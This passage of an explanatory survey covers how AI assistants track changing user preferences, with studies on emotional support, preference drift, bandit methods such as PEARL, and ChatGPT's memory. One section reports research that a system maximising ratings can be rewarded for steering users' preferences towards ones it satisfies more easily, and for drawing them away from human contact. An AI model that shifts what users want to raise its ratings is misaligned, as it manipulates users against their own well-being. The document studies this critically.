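The clearest experimental evidence comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. In two of the experiments, they then assigned the partner at random. After a five-minute text conversation, participants said whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared whichever partner people had originally wanted.

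Because people were assigned at random, the conversation must have caused most of this gap of almost 25 percentage points. It is less clear that talking to the AI made people more likely to prefer it. The group sizes implied by the reported tests suggest that about 68% of the people assigned to an AI and about 62% of those assigned to a human had wanted an AI at the start. By these estimates, the AI conversation raised the preference for AI by only two or three percentage points, and the human conversation lowered it by about 17. Both questions offered a choice between an AI and a stranger, but the second was about a future experience, so the before-and-after figures aren't strictly comparable.

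A choice made straight after a conversation may not last either, so Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They report that preferences moved from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This makes it less likely that the change was a temporary reaction, and suggests that it came from what people talked about, not just from using a chatbot every day.

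Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether personalisation adds to such effects. For five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and a third had no personal information. Over the five days, people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness changed, as did their sense of closeness to it, mainly because of repeated exposure. Personalisation did affect some attitudes and behaviour related to seeking advice and sharing information, and the two personalised versions had different effects.

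A company that compares its users' preferences before and after it introduces personalisation may credit the new feature with changes that any chatbot would have caused. All three groups in the experiment used a chatbot and answered the same daily surveys, so the measured effect of exposure may be partly due to the surveys.

A developer could measure how much the assistant itself changes preferences by randomly assigning users to get either answers adapted to them or a mix of styles. Both groups would take the short-gap retest, then repeat the same comparisons months later. Suppose short-gap agreement is 68% in both groups, and long-gap agreement, using made-up figures, is 60% with adapted answers and 63% with mixed ones. The estimated share of reversed preferences would then be 22% with adapted answers and 14% with mixed ones, so adaptation would account for eight points. If the reversals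 mostly favour whatever the system had been showing, habit is a more likely cause than events in people's lives.

### Whether to follow a change the system caused

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing what its users want, even if no one intends it. If some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, a system that maximises satisfaction over a long period does better when it moves users towards them.

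Suppose a short answer is worth 0.9 to our user and a long one 0.7, as before. Suppose also that after ten long answers she would get used to them, and would then value a long answer at 1.0 and a short one at 0.8. Over 100 questions, the system could always give her short answers, or give her long ones throughout. Which is better depends on whose preferences we use to judge. (The values are illustrative.)

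| Preferences used to judge | Short answers throughout | Long answers throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time of each answer | 90 | 97 |
| Her original ones | 90 | 70 |
| Her later ones | 80 | 100 |

A system trained to maximise her ratings would use the first row and give her long answers. One that considers only the next answer would not, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. Long answers get a higher total rating only if the system plans for more than 30 questions. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter planning horizon can reduce unwanted influence, but only partly, because a system can also change people by accident while maximising immediate ratings.

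The argument for following a change in preferences is that people often learn what they like by trying it. A user who has never seen a worked example may ask for short answers and then find that examples save her time. In the emotional-support experiments, people who had talked to an AI rated it as more supportive than they had expected, including those who had wanted a human. Holding people to their original preferences would disregard what they learn this way.

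A preference can change without the person being any better off. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier research on recommender systems, which raised the concern that these systems shape people's preferences instead of adapting to them, and may steer people away from their long-term well-being. Shi and colleagues worry that each conversation with an AI makes the next one more likely and that this reduces human contact. Ratings would not reveal this kind of problem, because they come from the person whose preferences have changed.

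Asking her whether she approves of the change doesn't fully settle the matter either, since she will answer with her new preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means for a system to serve someone whose preferences it can influence. Each definition either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or was too cautious to allow useful help. The researchers suspect there may be no simple solution.

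A developer can still treat some changes as safer to follow than others. If our user has come to like longer answers, wrongly following that change would do little harm, and she can easily change back. If she has stopped talking to friends about her problems, the harm could be large, and having more chatbot conversations, even ones she rates highly, is poor evidence that she is doing well. It also matters whether she has had a real choice. Before a system treats a taste for long answers as settled, it could show her some good short ones for a few weeks and then repeat the comparison. At 0.2 of regret for each answer she likes less, ten such answers would add up to 2.0, the same total as for the ten comparisons from which the system first learned her taste.

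## Updating a learned user model

A system that tracks changes in a user's preferences needs some way to set how many of her old answers to keep using. Old answers help average out her occasional mistakes, but they reflect what she used to want. Using only recent answers keeps the estimate of her preferences up to date but makes it noisier.

### How many recent answers to count

As before, a short pick scores +1 and a long pick scores −1. The average estimates how strongly the user prefers short answers, from +1 if she always picks them to −1 if she never does. Suppose the system averages her last *W* picks, each with noise variance σ², and her true preference moves by δ in the same direction from each pick to the next.

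Noise adds σ²/*W* to the expected squared error, because independent slips partly cancel. Drift adds to it because the answers are, on average, about *W*/2 answers old, so the estimate lags behind her current preference by about δ*W*/2. Squaring the lag gives

$$E(W) = \frac{\sigma^2}{W} + \frac{(\delta W)^2}{4}$$

A longer window lowers the noise term and raises the drift term. The best window is where the derivative is zero:

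$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{W^2} + \frac{\delta^2 W}{2} = 0, \qquad W^* = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

In this example, the noise variance is 1, as it would be for a user who picks the short and long options equally often, and the preference drifts by 0.02 per answer. (All values in this part are illustrative.) At that rate, a user takes 50 answers to go from always picking the short option to having no preference. The best window is about 17 answers, which gives a squared error of 0.088. This is a typical error of 0.3 on the scale from −1 to +1, or 15 percentage points in the user's estimated share of short picks.

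If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, the best window grows to about 27 answers and the error is 2.5 times as large. A user who answers carelessly therefore gets a worse estimate, even if the system adjusts its window for her.

The exact window size matters less. Using half the best size raises the error by 42% and using twice the best size raises it by 67%, so a developer who has to guess is better off guessing low.

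How often she answers matters a lot, because a preference that changes steadily over time moves further between answers when the answers are rare. Putting the best window back into the formula gives a lowest possible error of

$$E^* = \frac{3\sigma^2}{2W^*} \approx 1.19\,(\sigma^2\delta)^{2/3}$$

To halve this error, δ has to fall by a factor of 2^1.5, so she has to answer about 2.8 times as often. Without drift, twice as many answers would be enough. In the example above, going from one answer a week to nearly three halves the error, and the best window changes from 17 answers over 17 weeks to 34 answers over 12 weeks. If she answers only once a month, the best window is about six answers and the squared error rises to 0.23.

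If a user has given fewer answers than the best window holds, the system should count all of them. Our user is still in this position after ten weekly comparisons. Some changes are too fast for any window. Du and colleagues point out that interests, goals or context may change within days or even hours, and a system that gets one answer a week can't follow that. It would have to detect such changes from the request itself.

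### Windows, discounts and restarts

A sliding window gives full weight to the last *W* answers and none to the rest. Discounting instead shrinks the weight of every old answer by a fraction *a* each time a new one arrives. Noise then gives the estimate a variance of about σ²*a*/2, and the estimate lags by about δ/*a*. Both values match the window's when *a* is 2/*W*, so a discount of 12% per answer does as well as a window of 17 answers. Discounting is also simpler to run, since the system only needs to store a running average.

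If the user's preference reverses overnight, the average over a 17-answer window changes sign after nine new answers and the discounted average after six. After 17 new answers, the window no longer includes any outdated answers, but the discounted average still gives them 12% of the weight.

With a restart, the system discards all earlier answers when it detects a change and then uses every answer since. This suits a user whose preferences stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly, because after *n* new answers the error is σ²/*n* with no lag. The risk is that a false alarm erases everything the system had learned about her.

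When preferences reverse suddenly, adding up old picks at a reduced weight can still give them far too much influence. Take the earlier made-up figure that 22% of preferences reverse within six months, and suppose a hundred picks from six months ago establish beyond doubt that our user wanted short answers then. The odds that she still does are only 78 to 22, or about 3.5 to 1. At the 20% flip rate from the three-day retest, a single new pick gives odds of 4 to 1. One new pick of a long answer therefore slightly outweighs all hundred old picks, but in a discounted sum the old picks could outweigh several new ones. A system avoids this if it keeps a probability for each possible preference and allows for a possible reversal before each new pick.

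### Forgetting only what has changed

Windows, discounts and restarts discard evidence about all of a user's preferences at the same rate. Suppose our user now wants long answers but still likes a formal tone. A discount that halves the evidence about length also halves the evidence about formality, so the system has to relearn a preference that hasn't changed.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) calculates how much unnecessary uncertainty uniform forgetting adds. If a system describes answers by *d* features and the user's taste has changed on *s* of them, uniform forgetting has to add about *d*/*s* times as much total uncertainty as forgetting only the changed features. If the user's taste has changed on five of 128 features, the ratio is about 25.

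Their method, PEARL, chooses one of several candidate answers and then sees the user's rating of that answer only. A small neural network with about 100,000 parameters turns a description of the user and an answer into 128 features and predicts her rating, from 0 to 1. The language models that write the answers don't change. PEARL handles each question as follows:

1. It predicts the rating μ of each candidate. It also calculates an uncertainty σ, which is small if it has already seen many ratings of answers with similar features.
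2. It shows the candidate with the highest value of μ + 4εσ, where ε is an error tracker for this user. If its recent predictions were accurate, ε is close to zero and it simply picks the highest predicted rating. If they were poor, it leans towards answers it knows less about.
3. It lowers its uncertainty about answers like the one it showed, as ordinary methods do.
4. If the prediction error was larger than ε, it restores some uncertainty along the features of that answer, in proportion to the squared error. It never restores more than it started with.
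5. It updates the tracker to 0.3 times the old ε plus 0.7 times the latest error.
6. After every 1,000 interactions with all users, it retrains the network on up to 2,000 recent ratings and recalculates the uncertainties.

Our user used to like short, formal answers, and PEARL has seldom shown her long ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she now rates a short answer 0.3 where PEARL predicted 0.9. The error of 0.6 could raise her tracker from 0.10 to 0.45.

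| | Short formal answer | Long formal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total before the bad rating | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Total after the bad rating | 1.26 | 1.40 |

PEARL shows her a long answer next, although the network hasn't retrained and still predicts that she will like the short one better.

The restoring step works more slowly. An uncertainty of 0.2 is a variance of 0.04. The new rating would normally lower this to 0.0385, but the restoring step adds 0.0036 (0.01 times the squared error), which brings it to about 0.042. An error of 0.4 would have only just cancelled the confidence gained from the new rating. PEARL therefore becomes much less certain only after several bad predictions.

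Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy present a case like this one as an example of restoring uncertainty about length and not about formality, but the update rule acts on all the features of the answer PEARL showed, and that answer was formal as well as short. If one feature measured length and another formality, PEARL would become equally less certain about both. Its certainty about formality would stay the same only if the answer was neither formal nor casual. The retraining should eventually separate the two preferences, because formal answers will still get better ratings than casual ones of the same length.

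### Gains under artificial drift

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on ratings from PRISM. They kept the 5,011 interactions in which a user had rated four answers and the ratings differed clearly, and trained the network on half of each user's data. They then simulated drift by inverting all the ratings of half the users, so that each of those users' favourite answer became their lowest-rated. The table gives the average rating after ten passes through the data.

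| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Restart when the average error gets too high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without the restoring step | 0.616 |
| Discount of 0.1% per interaction | 0.614 |
| Greedy choice (always the highest prediction) | 0.601 |
| Discount of 1% per interaction | 0.581 |
| Window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No updating | 0.541 |

On a 100-point scale, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than greedy choice, 2.5 higher than the best neural bandit baseline and 2.0 higher than the best restart method. A bandit is a system that learns only from the results of the options it chooses, and the best bandit baseline was PEARL without the restoring step. When no ratings were inverted, PEARL scored 0.3 points lower than greedy choice, a difference that could be due to chance, so the extra exploration does little harm when preferences are stable.

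The ten passes are a serious limitation because a real user answers each question once. The filtered data contain only about 3.3 interactions per user, and PEARL went through the online half ten times. After one pass, it led greedy choice by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. PEARL helped this early only when most users had changed. It was 4.7 points ahead with three quarters of users inverted, but 1.3 points behind with a quarter inverted.

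The experiment also doesn't test the case that motivates the method, a user who changes in one respect only. It inverts all of a user's ratings, which changes her taste in length, formality and everything else at once. Forgetting everything about her should work fairly well after such a change, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works when only one preference changes.

It is also not a fair test of windows for individual users, because the largest window held 1,000 ratings from all users combined, which is less than one per user. A window of 17 answers from each user would be a very different method.

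Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested a gradual change, in which three quarters of the users moved to inverted ratings over three passes and stayed there. PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of greedy choice but only 0.2 points ahead of the version without the restoring step, so almost all the gain came from exploring more when predictions failed.

### Telling a change from a slip

PEARL's tracker gives 70% of its weight to the latest error, so it reacts to a change after one answer. It reacts to a slip just as quickly. Suppose a system uses such a tracker on comparisons and correctly predicts that our user will pick the short answer 80% of the time. A slip is then an error of 0.8 and raises the tracker from about 0.2 to 0.62, exactly as a real reversal would. (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested ratings and leave two-way feedback to future work.)

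This does limited harm because PEARL's response is small and temporary. Two ordinary picks bring the tracker back down to 0.24, so a false alarm leads to only one or two exploratory answers and a small loss of confidence. In the PRISM experiments, the restoring step acted on about 40% of interactions, and if the system restarted that often instead, it would know almost nothing about any user.

When the response is drastic, the system should wait for more evidence. A standard method is to keep a running total that goes up by one for every surprising pick and down by one for every expected pick, but never below zero. The system acts when the total reaches a threshold. The average waiting times below are for a user with a 20% flip rate whose preference either stays the same or reverses completely.

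| Threshold | Answers until a false alarm | Answers needed to notice a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |

A threshold of three looks like a good compromise. Someone who makes one comparison a week would cause a false alarm about every two and a half years, and the system would detect a real reversal in about a month. Raising the threshold by one makes false alarms about four times rarer and delays detection by less than two answers. With a flip rate of 27%, a threshold of three gives a false alarm every 58 answers and takes 5.3 answers to detect a reversal.

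*WASP* describes a rule for deciding when to update a system that learns from texts a user has written. The system keeps a running total of how much worse the personalised model predicts each new batch of the user's texts than the unpersonalised model does. When the total reaches a threshold, the system processes all the waiting texts together and resets the total to zero. With a threshold of 1, it updated 36% as often on Amazon reviews and 26% as often on scientific abstracts as when it updated after every batch. It kept about 94% of the improvement over the unpersonalised model, measured by how many words its texts shared with what the user wrote.

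Waiting saved work here but didn't improve the texts. One likely reason is that each batch held up to eight texts, which already averages out a good deal of noise. A system that receives one comparison at a time could gain more from waiting.

With a running total, a change of context can still look like drift, for example if our user's last three questions were all about contracts. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) discusses preferences that recur with the time of day or the day of the week. In its data on visits to places in New York, people went to offices and coffee shops on weekday mornings and to gyms and churches on weekend mornings. A method built to detect changes would have to detect the same change again every Saturday, and Shen, Zhan and colleagues argue that such methods do poorly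 on these patterns.

They divide the week into 35 periods and use a network to produce a separate set of preferences for each. The network learns from all the periods together, which matters because 35 answers from one user would average only one per period. For our user, dividing by type of question would probably be more useful than dividing by time of day.

### Asking first and correcting afterwards

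A user can tell the system directly that something has changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, PAHF, that stores each user's preferences as short notes. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks the user before it acts and learns from her answer. If it then does the wrong thing, she corrects it, and it revises the notes.

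The researchers tested it on 40 simulated users who asked a household robot for things such as a favourite drink, and on 20 simulated shoppers who each wanted particular product features. Once the assistant had learned the users' preferences, they replaced all of those preferences at once and let it learn the new ones. They measured success on new tasks in which the assistant received no feedback.

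| Method | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asking first only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Correcting afterwards only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The new preferences made some tasks easier, as the household score without memory shows, so scores can be compared only within a column. After the change, the household assistant that only asked questions before acting did worse than one with no memory. Because it had confident notes about every user, it detected no ambiguity and stopped asking.

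Adding questions to corrections made little difference to the household score after the change (68.8% against 68.3%). The main benefit was that the assistant made fewer mistakes while it was learning.

Liang and colleagues also prove that if preferences change *K* times and requests are otherwise clear, an assistant that updates after its first mistake following each change makes about *K* mistakes. One that never learns from corrections keeps making mistakes on a fixed share of requests. The proof assumes that each correction reveals what the user now wants, which a pick between two options doesn't do. A system that replaced its estimate after every surprising pick would in effect have a window of one answer, and with a 20% flip rate it would be wrong a fifth of the time even if her preferences never changed.

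A correction in words is better evidence, and it can also show whether a preference depends on context or has changed. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the assistant serves a user Coke, her favourite drink, and she replies that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The assistant can note that she prefers tea when sleepy and keep Coke as her favourite. When she later says she has switched to coffee, it can replace the note about tea.

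However, the simulated users corrected every mistake. Real users often leave mistakes uncorrected. The assistant can't update until it is corrected, so it would make more mistakes with real users after each change in their preferences.

### Preferences the system has stopped testing

A system that always shows its best guess may get no evidence about the alternatives. In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) ran into this problem with a system that writes personalised summaries of product reviews. For each user, the system assigns weights to ten product aspects, picks review sentences that match the weights and has a language model turn them into a summary. The user then scores the summary from 0 to 1.

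The system compares this score with a running average of her recent scores. If the difference is *g* and the share of the summary about aspect *k* is *zₖ*, it changes the weight of that aspect to

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta g z_k}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta g z_j}}$$

where η controls the size of the step. A summary that scores better than usual raises the weight of the aspects it covered, and a disappointing one lowers them. The system also keeps every weight above a small minimum. Without one, an aspect whose weight had fallen almost to zero would take a very long time to recover, since each update only multiplies the weight it already has.

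When simulated preferences were stable, updating raised a measure of how well the chosen sentences matched the user from 0.10 to 0.40 over the last 20 of 100 rounds. When a simulated user's interest instead shifted gradually from one aspect to another, a version that always picked the best-scoring sentences recovered only weakly, because it kept selecting sentences about the old aspect. A version that added some randomness to the choice shifted its weights to the new aspect, though with a delay.

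The gains were much smaller when the feedback came from outside the system's own description of users. When another language model played five users, updating raised the average score by about 0.02. Roy and colleagues also found that people preferred summaries written for their situation to general ones in 69.9% of comparisons, but that study didn't test updating.

The step size η shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so the system adapts more slowly the longer someone uses it. This is sensible if the user's preferences are fixed, but if they keep changing at a steady rate, the window formula implies a constant step size.

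Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used a simulation with ten users and a fixed set of ten options to show how much a lack of exploration can hurt performance. After they inverted every user's preferences, greedy choice scored 0.711, below the 0.776 from picking at random, while PEARL scored 0.848. The greedy system's poor results gave it no information about the nine options it wasn't showing.

How often should a system test a preference it thinks it knows? Suppose it learns about length only from comparisons, and shows our user one on every *k*th question. Each comparison costs 0.2 of regret, as before. If her preference reverses, the system needs about 4.5 comparisons to notice, so about 4.5*k* questions go by, each with a loss of 0.2. If a reversal happens once in *N* questions, the total loss is roughly

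$$0.2\left(\frac{N}{k} + 4.5\,k\right), \qquad \text{which is lowest at } k = \sqrt{N/4.5}$$

For one reversal in 1,000 questions, or somewhat less than two years of use at the rate of Google's programmers, *k* is about 15. Testing one question in 15 would cost her about 13 points of regret before the reversal and another 13 until the system noticed it. If reversals were four times as rare, the system should test half as often. (These figures are illustrative and leave out the time she spends on comparisons.)

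### Learning from the texts a user writes

Some systems learn from a user's own writing instead of her judgements, and for them an update means changing an adapter. Kim and Kim train each user's adapter at intervals and use only the 30% of new texts with the highest drift score. For a request *q* and the user's text *a*, the score is

$$S(q,a) = -\log\frac{p_{\text{adapter}}(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)} + \log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)$$

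Here *p*_adapter and *p*_base are the probabilities that the model assigns to her text with and without her adapter, averaged over the length of the text. The fraction raises the score of texts that the adapter doesn't yet predict well. The last term lowers the score of texts to which even the base model assigns a very low probability, because they may be garbled.

They tested this on writing by 100 researchers and 100 reviewers, divided by date into five periods. The numbers below are for the adapter alone and measure how many words the generated text shared with the real text.

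| Texts used for each update | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 30% with the lowest drift score | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| 30% at random | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| 30% with the highest drift score | 0.324 | 0.313 |

On abstracts, choosing texts by drift score worked better than training on all of them, but half of the improvement came from using fewer texts, since training on a random 30% achieved that much. On reviews, choosing by drift score did hardly better than choosing at random. Also looking up relevant older texts that the adapter still predicted poorly gave a larger improvement on abstracts, raising the score from 0.324 to about 0.35.

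In these real histories, a person's texts from the last period differed from those of the first about two to seven times as much as random samples of that person's texts differed from each other. Kim and Kim don't assume that all of this difference reflects changed preferences, and they acknowledge that passing noise or a sudden change of topic can also produce a high drift score.

Selecting the most surprising items would work badly with comparisons. Suppose our user makes 100 comparisons with a 20% flip rate and her preference doesn't change. Her 20 mistaken picks are the most surprising, so all of them would be among the 30 that the system selects, and two thirds of its training data would contradict her preference. A surprising text is much less likely to be a mistake, because a text of several hundred words carries far more information than one pick.

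*WASP* uses one shared network instead of training separately for each user. The network takes a new batch of the user's texts and a record of what it has already learned about her, and produces an updated record and a new adapter in a single step. A learned setting determines how much of the old record to keep. This is somewhat like discounting, except that the network can keep some parts of the record and revise others. An update takes about a tenth of a second on a data-centre graphics processor, and the record takes up 8.7 megabytes however long her history is.

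On real reviews and abstracts, the updating version did slightly better than a static version of the same network on all four measures. The word-overlap score rose from 0.329 to 0.336 on reviews and from 0.401 to 0.405 on abstracts. On abstracts, giving the model the user's whole history did better on two of the four measures.

A smaller experiment tested a case that PEARL's evaluation left out, in which only some of a user's preferences change. Each simulated user liked or disliked four film genres, and a second batch of ratings reversed some of these preferences, confirmed others and left the rest unmentioned. WASP then correctly predicted 100% of the reversed preferences and 99.7% of the unmentioned ones. A method that processed the new batch separately and then merged the results got 32.9% and 89.8% right, respectively.

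This result is good evidence that a system can revise one preference without losing another. But the network had trained on 96,000 cases of the same kind, and the simulated users stated their preferences without error. Nobody has shown that it would do as well with a real user who contradicts herself on one comparison in five.

### Choosing a method

The right update depends on what kind of evidence the user has given and how she seems to have changed. A developer could work through the possibilities in this order:

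1. If the user has said in words that she wants something different, change that preference at once, with any condition she mentioned, and leave the others alone.
2. If the surprising answers all come from one type of question or one time of the week, store a separate preference for that situation and don't forget anything.
3. If she has given fewer answers than the best window, count them all, unless most of them are many months old.
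4. If she has given more and seems to be changing gradually, discount old answers by about 2/*W* per answer. At the noise and drift assumed earlier, that is 12%.
5. If she seems to change rarely but suddenly, wait until surprising picks outnumber expected ones by about three. Then discard the old answers about that one preference.
6. If the system predicts ratings for many users with one shared network, make it explore more for those whose ratings it has started to predict badly, as PEARL does. Add the restoring step only if it helps in a test where users change in one respect at a time.
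7. If the evidence consists of her own texts, update an adapter in batches. WASP's approach suits a service with enough users to train the shared network, and Kim and Kim's suits one that already trains an adapter for each person.

Our user makes one comparison a week, and at least a fifth of her picks are wrong. For her, this mostly means keeping a simple count of her picks, separately for spreadsheets and contracts, and occasionally using a comparison to check that she still wants short answers.

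## Keeping written notes about a user current

Counting comparisons doesn't work for a user who never makes any. But people who use a chatbot every day reveal a good deal about themselves in passing, and a system can store this as short written notes. Taking notes needs no extra training and none of the user's time. The hard part is inferring from ordinary conversation what the user wants, where that preference applies and whether it is still true, and the user may never point out a wrong guess.

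### From conversation to note

A typical memory system extracts statements from past conversations, stores them, and retrieves the ones related to a new request (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, *MemSyco-Bench*, 2026).

Software usually retrieves notes by similarity. It converts the request and every note into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the notes closest to the request. A simpler design keeps all the notes in one file and adds the whole file to every prompt. The file has to stay short, so a language model occasionally merges and condenses the notes. *PACMI* (2026) warns that this repeated rewriting may introduce errors.

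Retiring a note is harder, because how similar a note is to a question doesn't show whether the note is still true. A note that our user likes short answers to work questions will be closely related to her next work question even if she stopped liking short answers last month.

A system could skip the notes and reread everything she has ever written, but this is expensive. When *PersonaMem-v3* tested how well models keep up with changed preferences, GPT-5.5 read about 413,000 tokens per question with the full history and 4,600 with notes. At the price assumed earlier, $1 per million tokens, 560 questions a year would cost $231 with the full history and less than $3 with notes.

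### Who decides what ChatGPT stores

Since April 2024, ChatGPT has kept notes about its users, which OpenAI calls saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 of these notes. They came from eighty people who requested their ChatGPT records under European data protection law and donated them to the researchers.

Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a user's request to store or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, with direct commands accounting for 4.6% of 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for expressions such as "remember" and "note that". They may have missed some requests, because the expressions they list are English and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Even if they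 missed half, ChatGPT would still have created over 90% of the entries without being asked.

Users can review, change and delete entries, but this gives them control mostly after an entry has been saved. Some of what they find may surprise them. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure.

In conversations that produced notes, about one user message in 11 led to a new note, while users of Google's programming assistant rated only 0.6% of turns. Notes therefore accumulate much faster than ratings. The researchers found that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said, but this doesn't show that a note is still true or that it applies beyond the original conversation. If our user once asked for a shorter email, the note "prefers short emails" is based on her words but may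 still be wrong.

### ChatGPT's June 2026 update

OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version of this memory in June 2026. The company acknowledges that saved memories tended to go out of date, and that ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. The technology news site Thurrott adds that entries could contradict each other and that users had to manage updates by hand.

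The new system uses a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, to go through many past conversations and produce an up-to-date picture of the user. A first version had supplemented the saved memories since April 2025. Users can read a summary of this picture, correct it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. The update went first to paying users in the United States. OpenAI says it has cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which makes it practical to offer them the feature too.

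The process also rewrites notes as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that she went there in July 2026, and ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants in Singapore. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, the new system is better at recalling facts, following preferences and staying current.

The Singapore example is an easy case because a trip has an end date. When a preference has no end date, such as liking short answers, the system needs evidence from the user to notice that it has ended, and she may give only an indirect hint.

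### A test that offers the old preference as an answer

*HorizonBench* tests whether models can use such hints. Language models generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. Some life events changed several of a user's preferences at once, and the user then mentioned the event without stating the new preferences. Each of the 4,245 test questions offers five replies to a user's message, and the model has to pick the one that suits the user's current preferences. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

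In one case, a restaurant owner going through a break-up responds well to comforting stories, but later events lead her to prefer step-by-step plans. When she asks for a boost of confidence before a radio debate, the correct option is a three-step plan, and the other options include a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without the full history, so the reply a model would choose by default is usually wrong.

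All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and all picked the old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. Both effects were modest. Accuracy averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, and the old preference made up 29.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 25% under an even spread. Most of the difficulty on this test comes from identifying the user's preferences at all, whether or not they have changed.

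A smaller experiment better isolates the problem of changing preferences. The researchers gave two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences, with different amounts of help.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
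| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 52.8% because they come from a different selection of questions. Within the table, removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, so a long history wasn't the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated what she now preferred raised the score by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

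The sentence helps because the model no longer has to infer an unstated preference from an event, for example that a new chief executive now wants direct advice instead of philosophical discussion. A paraphrase that avoided naming the new preference worked nearly as well. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made no difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 4.6 points. That could be due to chance or to this sentence also mentioning the event. Some of Gemini's 11 points may therefore have come from the reminder of the event.

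GPT-6 Astra was wrong half the time even when the user had stated the change, so inferring the change isn't its only problem. The intended answer isn't always obvious to people either. When three people saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority chose the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

The notes did worst, even though the researchers had told the models to record any preference that changed and why. A model that misses a change while writing its notes also loses the evidence that might have revealed the change later. This is a good reason to store the event along with any conclusion about it.

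### Why a search misses the event

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the whole history to between 40% and 43% when a search method selected ten turns from the conversations for it to read. The size of the drop depended on the method.

This happens because a search retrieves text that resembles the request. A request for encouragement resembles earlier conversations about encouragement, which contain the old preference. The conversation about the event describes a career change or a diagnosis and has little in common with the request. Keyword search retrieved that conversation for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same number of turns at random would have done so for 22.1%.

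A search can miss even a preference the user has expressed openly. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li and colleagues followed four simulated users through 99 sessions over four months. Each user had preferences on 14 matters, such as how much the assistant should write and whether it should act without asking. These preferences could differ between work and personal life. One user objected to a reminder the assistant had sent unprompted. All three search-based memories had stored the objection, but none retrieved it when the assistant next had to decide whether to send a reminder. One retrieved the earlier reminder without the objection.

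In a sample of such decisions, the three systems supplied a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases, while a notes file that the assistant read in full supplied one in 60 of 111. General preferences about how an assistant should behave also take up little space, so it seems better to include every note than to search for the right one.

### Notes applied in the wrong place

Although reading every note has its own risk, the assistant chose the right behaviour 59.2% of the time with the notes file, compared with 49.6% without any memory. In 25.4% of cases, it was right both before and after a preference changed, compared with 11.2% without memory.

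But it didn't get better at keeping work and personal life apart. When a user wanted different things in the two settings, the assistant got both right 14.4% of the time with the notes file and 21.8% without memory. There were only 18 such pairs of preferences, so the drop may be due to chance. The errors still show a clear pattern, with the assistant applying the preference from one setting to the other in 26.9% of cases. One user had asked it in a personal conversation to handle one task at a time. The notes file listed this as a general rule, and the assistant then followed it at work, where the user wanted related tasks organised together.

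Xiang and colleagues give an example closer to ours. Even if a user still likes concise writing, an assistant shouldn't leave required details out of a team report, because the report is for other people.

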